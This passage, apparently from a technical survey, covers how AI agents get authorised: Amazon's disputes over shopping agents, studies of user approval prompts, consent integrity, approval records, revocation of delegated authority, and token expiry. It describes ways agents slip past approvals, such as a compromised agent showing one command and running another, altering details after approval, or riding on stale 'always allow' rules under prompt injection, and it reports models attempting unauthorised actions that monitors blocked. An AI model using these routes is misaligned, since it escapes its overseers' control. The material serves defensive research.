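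Customers may now carry more of the legal risk. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon could bring claims against users. He saw problems with either answer, because people can't check the terms of every website they visit, but Amazon had stated its refusal clearly and websites need some legal means of keeping attackers out.

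Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon also amended its lawsuit. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that the district judge had cut some claims but let those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The decision does not settle those claims.

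Meanwhile Amazon had begun a second dispute, with Meta, over a personal agent called Muse that can shop. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. Bishop (2026) reported on 21 September, in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, that Amazon had blocked Muse after asking Meta to remove Amazon's site from it. According to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, customers who tried to use Muse on Amazon saw a warning that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had accepted. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta replies that the details go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them.

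Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* adds that Muse asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, and that a second agent, Sentinel, approves anything Muse sends online. These checks may protect the user, but neither amounts to consent from Amazon. Muse also runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer. If that machine is on Meta's servers, the requests do not come from the customer's own device, so Meta's position is closer to Power Ventures' than Perplexity's was.

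Amazon's own shopping agent buys from other companies' sites. Amazon says the agent identifies itself and that brands can opt out. This is more open than what Amazon accuses Meta of doing, but by relying on an opt-out, Amazon still treats a brand's silence as permission.

For now, services mostly enforce their refusals by detecting and blocking agents. Amazon's terms require an agent to identify itself with a short text in each web request. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine compared this to asking people to state their name at an unmonitored door. Its author proposed that each agent carry its own identity, with cryptographic proof of who delegated authority to it. A shop could then reliably recognise the agent and its user, but would still decide whether to allow them access.

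### How informed people's approvals are

Yan's study offers the most direct evidence on what people do when an agent asks for approval. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

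One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand and passed ten to the participants, including all seven unrequested ones. The last group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approval of every action | Model review first | Standing rules |
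|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Mean time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The standing rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left those decisions for later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133 and an "allow" rule permitted 15. It isn't clear why this group approved more when asked. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risky requests, but the study did not test this.

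These approvals may have been informed, since the prompts showed the amount or recipient in plain language and people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. Someone who approves the lounge pass has extended the task, so an agent that then buys it has not exceeded its authority. However, in the first two groups only about three quarters of outcomes matched what participants had earlier said they wanted for the same actions, which is better evidence of a problem than the approvals themselves. Some participants may have changed their minds when they saw the details, and others may have clicked without much thought.

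No real money or data was at stake, and the session took about eleven minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up. Yan also assigned some later recruits directly to the standing-rules group instead of at random. After correction for multiple comparisons, that group's result differed reliably from that of the group that approved everything, but not from that of the group with model review.

Li and colleagues recruited 16 people who already used AI agents. Before the study began, only 3 said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" to make prompts go away. The sample is small and comes from university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and the answers are self-reported. Still, if regular users behave like this, a recorded approval is weak evidence that anyone considered the request.

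### Per-action, standing and graded approval

Approval per action makes each consent as narrow and informed as possible, because the person sees the actual payee and amount. It also blocked the largest share of unrequested actions in Yan's study, although people still let 40% through. It suits actions that are rare and hard to reverse. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls a day would produce too many prompts for anyone to consider each one properly.

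Standing approval lets people decide in advance, when they have time to think and no agent is waiting for an answer. The 16 "never" rules in Yan's study stopped 31 unrequested actions without prompting the user. But software has to work out which rule covers which tool. When Yan tested a language model on this using only the tools' descriptions, a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it was meant to block.

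Standing approval is also too broad in its usual form, an "Always Allow" button that covers every later use of a tool. Someone who clicks it for a file-search tool so that the agent can look up prices has also allowed the agent to search her private folders.

*Options, Not Clicks* proposes a middle course called ConLeash. The system describes each tool call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what effect the call has. When it needs approval, it offers several scopes, such as this file, its folder or the folder above. The user's choice becomes a boundary. A later call goes ahead without a prompt only if it is no wider than an approved boundary in any of the four properties and stays within the chosen folder. Users can also set prohibitions that no later approval can override, such as never sending a tax form to anyone.

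Participants used both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. They chose "Always Allow" for 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts, but each of these ConLeash approvals applied only within a boundary. The boundaries spared participants prompts for 41.9% of tool calls, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. The study measured what participants chose and how they felt about it, which doesn't fully show whether they understood the boundaries.

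Li and colleagues also replayed 50 work sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. In 291 of these calls, the agent went beyond what the user had approved. "Always Allow" caught none of them, a commercial model-based reviewer caught 6, and ConLeash caught 278. The researchers identified these 291 calls using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, so the test favours their system. They also acknowledge that the commercial reviewer has a different purpose, to stop actions that are dangerous in themselves.

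ConLeash relies on a language model to describe each call, so a wrong description can produce a wrong decision. Describing a call takes 4.69 seconds unless the system has prepared the description in advance, whereas checking the boundary takes about 8 milliseconds. ConLeash also can't express time limits such as "allow for today".

The company could use all three for the invoices. Mara's standing approval would cover ordinary payments to listed suppliers. When the agent reaches the ninth invoice, the purchasing manager could approve only that invoice or add the supplier to the list, with the narrower choice first. Any change to a supplier's bank details would need its own approval, because one wrong account number could misdirect every later payment.

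## Tying an approval to the action that runs

Suppose the purchasing manager decides to approve only the ninth invoice, for €700. Her approval passes through five stages before the money moves, and each stage has its own requirement:

1. **Proposal.** The agent asks to pay the invoice. The monitor must record the complete request, including any details missing from the agent's summary.
2. **Display.** The manager's phone shows the payee, account number and amount. These must come from the recorded request.
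3. **Decision.** She taps "approve". Her answer must apply to the request on her screen, and the agent must not be able to give it for her.
4. **Storage.** The monitor saves the approval. The record must keep every detail she relied on.
5. **Execution.** The payment service is about to release the money. The request must still match the record, and the facts behind her decision must still hold.

If the agent changes the account number after she taps "approve", the first four stages have worked correctly, but she has not consented to the payment.

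### Consent Integrity

Many coding agents write the text of their own approval prompts. An agent under an attacker's control can therefore describe a harmless command and run a different one. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, calls the missing safeguard Consent Integrity. It has two requirements:

- **Trusted display.** A trusted component outside the agent works out what the action will do and shows this to the person. The agent can't alter the prompt or answer it.
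- **Binding.** The approval permits only the action that the person approved.

The display has to include facts that matter for security, such as where data will go and whether the action permanently deletes anything. For the binding, the monitor computes a hash of the approved action, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes. If *a* is the approved action and *a*′ is the action about to run, the monitor allows *a*′ only if

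hash(*a*′) = hash(*a*)

Neither requirement is enough alone. Without binding, the agent can replace the account number after the manager has seen the correct one on a trusted display. Binding makes the payment match the record exactly, but if the display isn't trusted, she may have read a false description of the payment.

Digital signatures have a similar requirement, known as "what you see is what you sign", but it is harder to meet for agents. A payment has a few fields that anyone can read, whereas a coding agent may start a program whose effects no software can fully determine in advance. Weng therefore asks only that the monitor report every relevant fact it can establish and label an action "uninspectable" if it can't classify it. The person may then have to decide without a full explanation, but the prompt doesn't present the action as safe.

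Weng's prototype analyses commands and enforces the binding, but it assumes complete mediation and a display that the agent can't tamper with. Consent Integrity also doesn't guarantee that the person understands the prompt, even when the prompt is accurate.

An approval prompt can describe an action accurately and still leave out why it matters. For example, a user has told the agent not to send confidential information outside the company, and the agent asks to email a summary to an auditor. The prompt doesn't show that the agent wrote the summary from a confidential report. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes that the prompt repeat the user's restriction word for word, show the exact action that the monitor recorded, and state the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps. The user can inspect the events behind each claim, and the prompt marks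 any gaps in the evidence.

### What the record must contain

European rules for remote payments offer a useful model. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code works only for that combination. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, extend this principle to every detail of an agent's action. For the ninth invoice, the record might look like this:

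| Field | Recorded value | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Pay | The agent uses the approval to change the supplier's bank details |
| Target | The supplier and its account number | The money goes to another account |
| Arguments | €700 for invoice 9 | The agent pays a larger amount |
| Acting principal | The agent working for Mara | Another agent uses the approval |
| Expiry | 5 p.m. today | The agent pays next month, after circumstances have changed |
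| Number of uses | One | The agent pays the invoice twice |

The record must also identify the manager, so that the monitor can check that she had the power to approve the payment. *Approval Laundering* (2026) describes a similar credential that also identifies the session, which prevents the agent from using the approval in another session.

In Kodathala and colleagues' design, the manager's phone signs a hash of the action with a key that the agent can't reach. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that her phone signed this approval. But the component that signs the hash doesn't display the action, so the signature is evidence that she saw the payment details only if the page displayed them correctly.

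The monitor also has to check that a single approval meets every condition. Santos-Grueiro gives an example about support tickets, adapted here to invoices. Suppose the manager approves invoice 9, the supplier sends a corrected version, and she approves that too but then withdraws the second approval. Her first approval is still in force but covers the old version. If the monitor separately looks for an approval in force and an approval of the current version, it finds both and pays, although no approval in force covers the corrected invoice.

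An approval may record the exact request without determining its effect. Suppose a user approves "pay all outstanding invoices from this supplier" when there are two, and a third arrives before the agent pays. The agent then pays all three under the same approval. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* tested 1,377 requests from language models in four controlled settings. When the approval covered a tool, a session or a set of arguments, 7.8% of requests led to an unsafe effect broader than the one approved.

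The proposed remedy, EffectGuard, does a trial run to find out what the request would do, asks the person to approve that result, then checks just before execution that the effect has not become broader. It allowed no unsafe broadened effects in the tests. Developers could instead replace a phrase such as "all outstanding invoices" with the actual invoice numbers before asking for approval. This worked well where it was possible, but it was possible in only 49.0% of cases and still let some unsafe effects through.

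### Seventeen flaws in agent products

Santos-Grueiro's seventeen security advisories show that products have failed at several of these stages. Thirteen concern the agent software OpenClaw, and the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code have two each.

For the twelve in which nothing had changed but the approval never covered the effect, the vendors' fixes show what was missing:

- In two, the prompt left out some of the command's arguments. The fix displays them.
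- In four, a saved approval left out a detail such as the folder or the machine. The fix adds it to the record.
- In six, the product ran something outside the approval, such as another program or the same command on another machine. The fix adds a check on what is about to run.

In the other five, the approval still applied after a change to a script's text, the program a command name referred to, the folder a link pointed to, a saved configuration entry, or the policy for a queued action.

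Checking only for changes since the approval would have missed the first twelve. Rechecking authority at the commit point therefore helps only if the record shows exactly what the person approved.

The split between twelve and five does not show how often each failure happens, because Santos-Grueiro included only flaws that vendors had published and fixed, and most come from one product. He also excluded forged approvals, actions that ran without any approval, and four ambiguous cases.

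### When the approved script stays the same

Comparing a script's text with the approved version detects a rewritten script, but not a change to another file that the script uses. Suppose the manager approves a payment script that reads the supplier's account number from a separate file. If someone changes the number in that file, the unchanged script sends the money to a different account.

*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) uses a software deployment to demonstrate the problem. The approved file starts a script, which reads a list of permissions from a third file. After the approval, Hossen added administrator rights to that list.

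| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the approved file (first characters) | 30c709dd | 30c709dd |
| Permissions that the run deploys | read | read, admin |
| Check of the approved file alone | accepts | accepts |
| Hash of all three files (first characters) | 843072bb | e250cbcf |
| Check of all three files | accepts | refuses |

Hossen defines a task's authority set, *A*, as the project files that the task's configuration leads it to read. An approval has authority-set integrity if the set of files it covers, *S*, includes all of *A*. If *S* = *A*, the approval is also exact, so changes to unrelated files don't invalidate it. If a tool loads a whole folder, the approval must also cover the folder's list of files, because someone could add a new file.

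Such changes are common in ordinary software development. Hossen examined 5,251 recorded changes in 20 public projects, and 542 of them altered a file in the authority set. In 296 of those (54.6%), the approved file stayed the same. One project accounts for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%.

Listing the files that an approval covers is harder than hashing them. When Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to produce approval records, the agents calculated the hash correctly in 61 of 62 runs. But in 16 runs on the same deployment, they chose five different sets of files, and two of those runs left out all 42 files that describe what the deployment creates. The monitor should therefore calculate the hash itself and take the list from a source it can check, such as the deployment tool's record of its inputs.

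The authority set covers only files in the project, but a script may also download software or contact other services. *Agent Approval Laundering* (2026) more broadly requires the approval record to cover every type of effect the command causes, including the effects of programs it starts.

### When "always allow" outlives its context

Most approvals for a single action expire before circumstances can change much. A standing approval may last for months, and the user may forget why she gave it. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how eight coding agents save approvals. Four keep rules that allow later actions without another prompt. OpenCode saves the exact command, Codex its opening words, Gemini CLI the basic command, and Goose only the name of the tool.

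The researchers tested how much these rules allow by collecting approvals from ordinary tasks and applying them to new actions that would otherwise have needed a prompt. Goose's rules allowed all of these actions after a single task. Gemini CLI's rules allowed 12% after one task and 84% after 64. After 64 tasks, Codex's rules allowed 12% and OpenCode's allowed 11%.

The researchers then tested whether saved approvals help attackers. They ran 508 cases from the AgentDojo benchmark on six language models, keeping the approvals from 64 earlier tasks. Four models showed a clear effect:

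| What a saved approval covers | Attacks that succeeded, range over four models |
|---|---|
| Every use of the tool | 11.4–35.1% |
| A limited group of resources | 1.6–11.6% |
| One exact resource | 1.2–3.9% |
| Progent's policy for the current task | 0–0.9% |
| The current task only (a system called PAuth) | 0% |
| Nothing, because the system saves no approvals | 0% |

The other two models succeeded in at most 0.4% of cases because they rarely attempted the harmful action. A longer history of approvals did not consistently make models attempt the harmful action more often, but it let more of those attempts run without an approval prompt.

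The researchers also tested Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose directly on 55 cases in which the approved action stayed the same but its surroundings changed, for example the contents of a file it used. Saved approvals raised the attackers' success rate by 24.9 percentage points on average. Both experiments assume that an attack stops whenever the user is prompted again. In practice people approve some harmful requests, as Yan's participants did with unrequested actions, so the effect of saved approvals may be smaller than measured.

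Zhang and colleagues explain that attacks remain under exact matching because consent is "lossily compiled", meaning that a saved rule keeps only part of the information that justified the approval. Suppose the manager approves all future payments to a supplier because the company has a contract with it. If the rule records only the supplier's name, it stays in force after the contract ends.

Li and colleagues point out that restricting an "Always Allow" rule to a project folder in Claude Code determines when the rule applies but doesn't limit which folders the tool can reach.

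A standing approval can be sound under Santos-Grueiro's rules if its recorded scope covers all the inputs to an operation and the monitor derives a specific permission from it for each action. The policy must also list the outside facts the approval depends on. For the supplier, that means recording the account number and payment limit, and checking that the contract is still in force.

### How narrow an approval should be

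Narrow approvals require more prompts, while broad ones allow more effects that the person never considered. Weng's prototype shows both problems. It keeps a list of trusted tools that can run without a prompt when the command appears harmless. Of 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary commands in a public catalogue, it let 10.0% through without a warning, all of them using trusted tools. Of 28,798 normal commands in a separate catalogue, it prompted for approval on 95.9% and labelled 87.0% uninspectable.

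A shorter list of trusted tools would catch more misuse but produce even more prompts. The figure for normal commands probably overstates the burden on one developer, since the catalogue includes thousands of tools she would never use. In 83.4% of the commands, the only reason for the uninspectable label was that the tool was not on the list. She could add the tools she uses, but each addition would give an attacker another tool to misuse.

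The details an approval covers also matter. In Hossen's data, an approval tied to a snapshot of the whole project would end at every one of the 5,251 changes. An approval tied to the authority set would need renewal 542 times, or about once in ten changes. Checking only the approved file would reduce this to 246, but it would miss 296 changes to things the run reads. Tying approval to the authority set therefore avoids most of the unnecessary prompts without missing those changes. The tests of EffectGuard support this, because locking everything to a snapshot also prevented unsafe effects but blocked harmless changes that EffectGuard allowed.

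A precise approval can also cover several payments. Kodathala and colleagues let a person leave particular fields open within a stated limit, for a fixed number of uses and until an expiry date. The manager could approve up to five payments of no more than €1,000 each, made to the new supplier's current account by the end of the month. She would not see each invoice first, but the company would lose at most €5,000 even if all five payments were mistakes.

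## What a revocation removes

If only Mara authorised the agent to pay invoices, it has to stop when the company withdraws her authority. If the company also authorised the agent directly, the agent can continue. Its permissions before the revocation were the same in both cases. A monitor that treats both cases the same way will either block payments that the company itself approved or allow payments that nobody still authorises.

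After Mara's grant is revoked, the agent keeps only the permissions that the direct grant covers. If that grant is limited to invoices under €1,000, the agent can't use it for a €1,500 invoice that only Mara's grant allowed.

### The choices in a revocation

These outcomes assume that a permission lasts as long as an independent grant supports it, but a company could choose other rules. "Revocations: A Classification" (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classifies the options, based on rules that database systems already used. The classification has three dimensions with two options each, which gives eight kinds of revocation. "Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP" (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) turns it into executable rules.

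Propagation concerns whether a revocation also affects the grants that the person has made. If the company revokes Mara's authority globally, the agent and the sub-agent lose whatever depended on her. If the company revokes it locally, only Mara loses authority. The agent's grant then needs a new source, so the system replaces it with an identical grant from the company. The original database model had only global revocation, and *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) added a local form.

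Dominance determines whether a revocation also removes grants that others made to the same principal. Suppose Mara authorised a colleague, and both of them authorised the agent. If Mara weakly revokes her grant to the agent, the agent can still use the colleague's grant. A strong revocation removes that grant too, because the colleague's authority comes from Mara. A grant made directly by the company would remain, since the company's authority doesn't depend on her.

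Resilience concerns whether the permission can return. A delete removes the grant from the records, and anyone with enough authority can make a new one. A negative revocation keeps the grant but adds a prohibition that makes it inactive. In Cramer and colleagues' version, Mara's prohibition blocks only her own grant, and lifting it makes that grant active again. Hagström and colleagues also had a stronger prohibition in mind. Cramer and Casini explain in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* that this prohibition overrules grants that other people make later, until someone withdraws the prohibition.

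A company can use one of the two kinds of prohibition to suspend an agent for a weekend and have the agent's old grants revive on Monday. It can use the other to prevent a colleague from authorising Mara again after it dismisses her.

### Using timestamps to find unsupported grants

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes a method for revoking permissions in System R, an IBM research database. It defines the correct result of a revocation as the state the system would be in if nobody had made the revoked grant.

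Checking whether each principal still has some grant does not always give this result, because principals can authorise each other in a circle. Suppose the sub-agent can delegate and the following grants exist:

| Time | Grant |
|---|---|
| 10 | Company to Mara |
| 20 | Mara to agent |
| 30 | Agent to sub-agent |
| 40 | Sub-agent to agent |

At time 50 the company revokes Mara's authority, which also removes her grant to the agent. The agent still has a grant from the sub-agent, and the sub-agent has one from the agent. A simple check would let both continue, although neither is still connected to the company.

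Griffiths and Wade avoid this by comparing times. When a principal loses a grant, the system finds the earliest remaining grant that gives the principal the same right and allows it to delegate. The system deletes every grant of that right that the principal made before then, and repeats the procedure for each recipient. In the example, the agent's remaining grant dates from time 40, so the system deletes the grant the agent made to the sub-agent at time 30. The sub-agent now has no authority, so the system also deletes its grant to the agent.

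The order of grants can also matter when there is no circle. Suppose the agent's grant at time 40 comes from the company instead of the sub-agent. When the company revokes Mara's authority, the agent can still pay, but the sub-agent can't, because without Mara the agent would have had no authority to pass on at time 30. If the company had authorised the agent at time 25, the sub-agent would have kept its permission. A monitor that follows this rule must therefore store when each grant was made as well as who made it.

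The agent could not protect the sub-agent by delegating again at time 45. The original method keeps only the earliest time for a repeated grant, so the system would still date the grant to time 30 and delete it. This contradicts Griffiths and Wade's definition, because the grant at 45 would have been valid without Mara. Ronald Fagin identified this kind of error in "On an Authorization Mechanism" (1978) and proved that a version that keeps repeated grants is correct.

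Griffiths and Wade also noticed that people can't predict what their revocations will do if they can't see the recipient's other grants, so they proposed optional labels. Mara could label her grant "March invoices", and the agent could use the same label when it delegates to the sub-agent. If Mara revokes the labelled grant, the sub-agent loses its permission even if the agent can still pay under a separate grant from the company.

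### Dismissal, a finished task and a stolen key

Cramer and colleagues contrast an employee who changes jobs with one who has abused her rights. The people she authorised may still need their permissions after a job change, but after abuse the company has reason to distrust the grants she made. The same reasoning suggests different rules for other situations:

| Situation | Grants made by that principal | Other grants to that principal | New grants |
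|---|---|---|---|
| Mara changes jobs | Keep, with the company as the source | Keep if her new job needs them | Allow |
| The company dismisses Mara for misconduct | Remove if they depend on her | Remove | Block |
| The agent finishes the invoices | Remove if they were for this task | Keep | Allow for a new task |
| Someone steals the agent's key | Suspend and review | Suspend | Allow only for a new key |

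A strong global revocation seems to suit the dismissal because it removes all of Mara's authority and whatever depends on it, but Cramer and Casini found a fault in Hagström and colleagues' definition. Suppose the company has authorised both Mara and the agent directly. If Mara also authorises the agent just before the company's strong global delete, the agent loses its direct grant as well, whereas it keeps that grant if she tries just afterwards. Someone who expects to be dismissed could exploit this to disable an agent that the company relies on. A safer rule removes every grant to Mara, but removes other principals' permissions only if every chain supporting them goes through her.

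When a task ends, the company can revoke the grants labelled with that task. This also ends any permissions the agent delegated for the task, while everyone keeps their permissions for other work. The company should delete these grants rather than deactivate them, so they can't become active again when it next authorises Mara.

An agent whose key has been stolen should lose its authority even if it holds an independent grant, because the thief can use that grant too. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a design for revoking delegations between agents, therefore distinguishes removing one delegation from removing all of an agent's authority. It treats the second as appropriate for a compromised key. The thief may also have authorised other agents, so the company needs to review those grants. Timestamps can help it separate delegations made before the theft from later ones, if it knows when the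 theft happened.

A compromised principal may also revoke other people's permissions. Cramer and Casini describe a user who deletes a colleague's authority and later loses the power to make such revocations. The colleague's authority does not return, because the system has deleted the record of it. If the system had instead stored the revocation as a prohibition, it could have cancelled the prohibition when the user lost that power.

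### The ResidualAuth theorem

The monitor needs enough history to apply whatever rule the company chooses for dependent grants. In Choi and colleagues' model, only authorised principals can make grants or revoke the ones they made. Repeating a grant or revoking one that doesn't exist has no effect.

The model has two versions. In the cascading version, the system deletes all grants made by principals who have lost their authority. In the persistent version, it keeps these grants on record, but they have no effect. If the company reinstates Mara a month later, the agent regains its old permission in the persistent version, whereas in the cascading version Mara has to authorise the agent again.

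The lower bound from the first section holds in both versions. For *N* ≥ 2 principals besides the company, there are at least 2 to the power *N*(*N*−1)/2 histories with the same reachability (who can reach whom through chains of grants), but any two of them require different decisions after some future sequence of events.

The proof has five steps:

1. Call the company *v*₀ and put the other principals in order as *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, where *n* = *N*. Let each principal authorise the next. Every principal can then reach all those after it.
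2. Add any selection of shortcuts, meaning grants that skip at least one principal. They don't change who can reach whom, because the chain already connects the same pairs. There are *N*(*N*+1)/2 forward pairs and the chain uses *N* of them, so *N*(*N*−1)/2 shortcuts are possible. Each may be present or absent, which gives 2 to the power *N*(*N*−1)/2 selections.
3. Take any two different selections. At least one shortcut, from *v*ᵢ to *v*ⱼ, is in one selection but not the other.
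4. In both histories, let every principal before *v*ⱼ except *v*ᵢ revoke its grant to *v*ⱼ. They can all do this because the chain still authorises them.
5. Let *v*ⱼ try to use the permission. Only the shortcut from *v*ᵢ could still authorise it, so the monitor must allow the attempt in one history and refuse it in the other.

With *N* = 2, the only possible shortcut is from the company to the agent, which gives the two histories at the start of this section. For *N* = 4, suppose the sub-agent has also authorised a helper. The chain is company, Mara, agent, sub-agent, helper, and there are six possible shortcuts:

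- from the company to the agent, the sub-agent or the helper;
- from Mara to the sub-agent or the helper;
- from the agent to the helper.

This gives 2⁶ = 64 histories with the same reachability. Consider two that differ only in whether Mara authorised the helper. In both, the company, the agent and the sub-agent then revoke any grants they made to the helper, and the helper tries to pay an invoice. The monitor must allow the payment if Mara authorised the helper and refuse it otherwise. It therefore needs at least 64 states to distinguish these histories.

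### Memory with and without revocation

If nobody can revoke anything, the monitor needs to store only *S*, the set of principals that can currently pay. It allows a payment if the payer is in *S*, and a grant if the giver is the company or is in *S*. After a valid grant, it adds the recipient to *S*. Each decision and each new value of *S* depend only on the current *S* and the request, so by induction two histories with the same *S* lead to the same decisions on the same later requests.

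Revocation breaks this argument at the update, because the monitor can't work out the new *S* from the old one.

Choi and colleagues' formulas give these figures for one right and four principals besides the company:

| Rule | States the monitor must distinguish | Bits needed | Growth of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revocation | 2⁴ = 16 | 4 | In proportion to *N* |
| Persistent grants | 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | 16 | In proportion to *N*² |
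| Cascading deletion | 47,861 | 16 | Approximately in proportion to *N*² |

The table leaves out an extra state that the formal model uses for histories with an invalid step. Cascading deletion saves little memory because in most possible combinations of grants, every principal is connected to the company, so there is nothing to delete.

A company could reduce the memory needed by letting each principal have only one direct grantor. The memory needed then grows in proportion to *N* log *N*. But the agent could no longer have separate grants from Mara and the company, so it could not continue under one after losing the other.

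A system that keeps less information than the theorem requires will make errors. Suppose each of the six shortcuts is equally likely to be present or absent, and the system keeps only three bits of information about them. Someone then picks a shortcut at random and asks a question whose answer depends on it. Another theorem by Choi and colleagues implies that the system will be wrong at least 11% of the time, however much computation it does. With no information about the shortcuts, it will be wrong half the time on average.

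These results assume that a principal needs only one live chain to be authorised. The memory figures would change if, for example, both Mara and the purchasing manager had to authorise the agent.

### Testing language models on paired histories

Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models could decide correctly after a revocation. They created pairs of histories with the same current permissions, reachability, later revocation and question, but the correct answer was "allow" for one history and "deny" for the other. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both correctly, so a model that always gave the same answer would score zero.

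Four open-weight models each received 16 pairs. With only an automatically produced extract of events of up to 256 tokens, three models got no pairs right and the fourth got two. When a trusted system also supplied the correct decision for the question, three got all 16 right and the fourth got 15. No model got any pairs right when given replies in the same format but without any information from the authorisation records.

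The improvement shows that models can use a correct decision when they receive one, but not that they worked out the permissions, since the trusted system had already done that. The low scores with extracts don't show that models can't work out permissions. GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right with the full history and none with the extracts. In all 32 pairs, the extracts of the two histories were identical, so they lacked the information needed to tell the histories apart.

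In another test, two models had to keep their own records in a limited memory as events arrived. Each answered questions about 96 pairs:

| Information available for the answer | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own records | 57 of 96 | 61 of 96 |
| The full history | 90 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
| An exact record of the grants | 94 of 96 | 88 of 96 |

The exact records always fitted within the memory limit, so lack of space does not explain the lower scores. The comparison isn't perfect, because the instructions described the exact records as complete but warned that the models' own records might have omissions.

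In 30 of the 32 pairs about expiring grants, Gemma's records contained enough information for a program to answer four test questions correctly, but Gemma itself got only 15 of those 30 pairs right. For an agent that pays invoices, it therefore makes sense for the monitor to keep the records and compute the decision. In a separate test with Qwen, a monitor stopped all eight unauthorised actions that the model attempted in 128 histories. In a different set of runs without enforcement, the model also attempted eight unauthorised actions, and all of them took effect.

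The experiments used artificial histories, a few models and mostly one run per case, so they can't show how often agents in real companies would make these mistakes. Because a fixed program produced the event extracts, the experiments also didn't test what a model would have kept.

### Revoking one delegation with VERA

VERA identifies which agents lose their authority when someone withdraws a single delegation. Write *G* for the graph of grants, *e* for the withdrawn grant and reach(*G*) for all principals that have a chain from a trusted source such as the company. VERA removes

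reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

which means everyone who could be reached before the revocation but can't be reached afterwards. A program can compute this with two searches of the graph. If the company also authorised the agent directly, withdrawing Mara's grant to it removes nobody. The sub-agent also keeps its permission, even if the agent delegated to it before receiving the direct grant. This is where VERA differs from Griffiths and Wade's method, which would remove the sub-agent's permission in that case.

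VERA can preserve more legitimate work, while the older method prevents a new grant from supporting earlier delegations. If the company authorises the agent directly for a new purpose, it may not want that grant to support the agent's earlier delegations. Limiting the grant to the new purpose would prevent this under either method.

One simpler method removes the recipient and everyone below it, even agents that should stay because they have another source of authority. Another follows the chain only within the organisation where the revocation started, so it can miss an outside agent whose only authority came through the withdrawn grant.

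Liu and colleagues compared the methods using 500 runs of workflows they built in LangGraph, a software framework for agents. Across 1,960 withdrawals, removing everyone below the recipient gave the intended result in 35.7% of cases, and stopping at the organisation's boundary did so in 49.0%. VERA gave the intended result every time, but its own formula defined that result, so its score mainly shows that the software works as intended. The more useful finding is how often the simpler methods differed from VERA, but this depends on the workflows, and the 500 runs came from only 25 combinations of workflow and input, each repeated 20 times.

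Liu and colleagues also found agents with more than one incoming link in 31 of 47 graphs from public LangGraph applications. This suggests that shared agents are common, but a link in these graphs may pass control from one step to the next without granting any authority.

When several grants are revoked at once, the program should remove them all before searching the graph, or update the graph after each withdrawal. Suppose Mara and the purchasing manager have both authorised the agent, and both withdraw their grants. Either grant alone would keep the agent authorised, so if the program calculates the effect of each withdrawal on the original graph and combines the results, it removes nobody, even though the agent has no grant left. In 39,991 test cases on random graphs, combining separate results missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

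Outside organisations can check VERA's result without asking a central service. They receive a signed chain of live grants for every agent that keeps its authority and, for every agent that loses it, a signed list of all the grants that agent had accepted. Without this list, someone could hide a live grant and make an authorised agent appear to have lost its authority. Checking this evidence took about 0.46 seconds for a graph of 2,000 agents. The method assumes that organisations don't sign contradictory records, and it covers only the revocations that the checker has already received.

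VERA would also need a different formula for joint authorisation. If company policy required both Mara and the purchasing manager to authorise the agent, withdrawing either grant should stop it. The current formula would let the agent continue because one chain remains.

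## Making a revocation take effect before the next action

After the company determines that the agent and the sub-agent lose their authority along with Mara, the change still has to reach the services that carry out their requests. A payment service, a file store and an email gateway may each keep a copy of the old permissions, and the agents can keep using each service until its copy expires or a message corrects it.

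### How many calls fit into the delay

Many services check an agent's credential without contacting the company about each request. The credential is usually a signed token that lists what the agent may do and when the token expires, and the service checks the signature and the expiry time. This is fast and works even when the company's servers are down. But if the company issues a token at 9:00 that expires at 9:05, and revokes Mara's authority at 9:01, the service will accept the token for another four minutes.

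The number of calls the agent can make after a revocation has a simple limit:

calls after revocation ≤ calls per second × token lifetime in seconds

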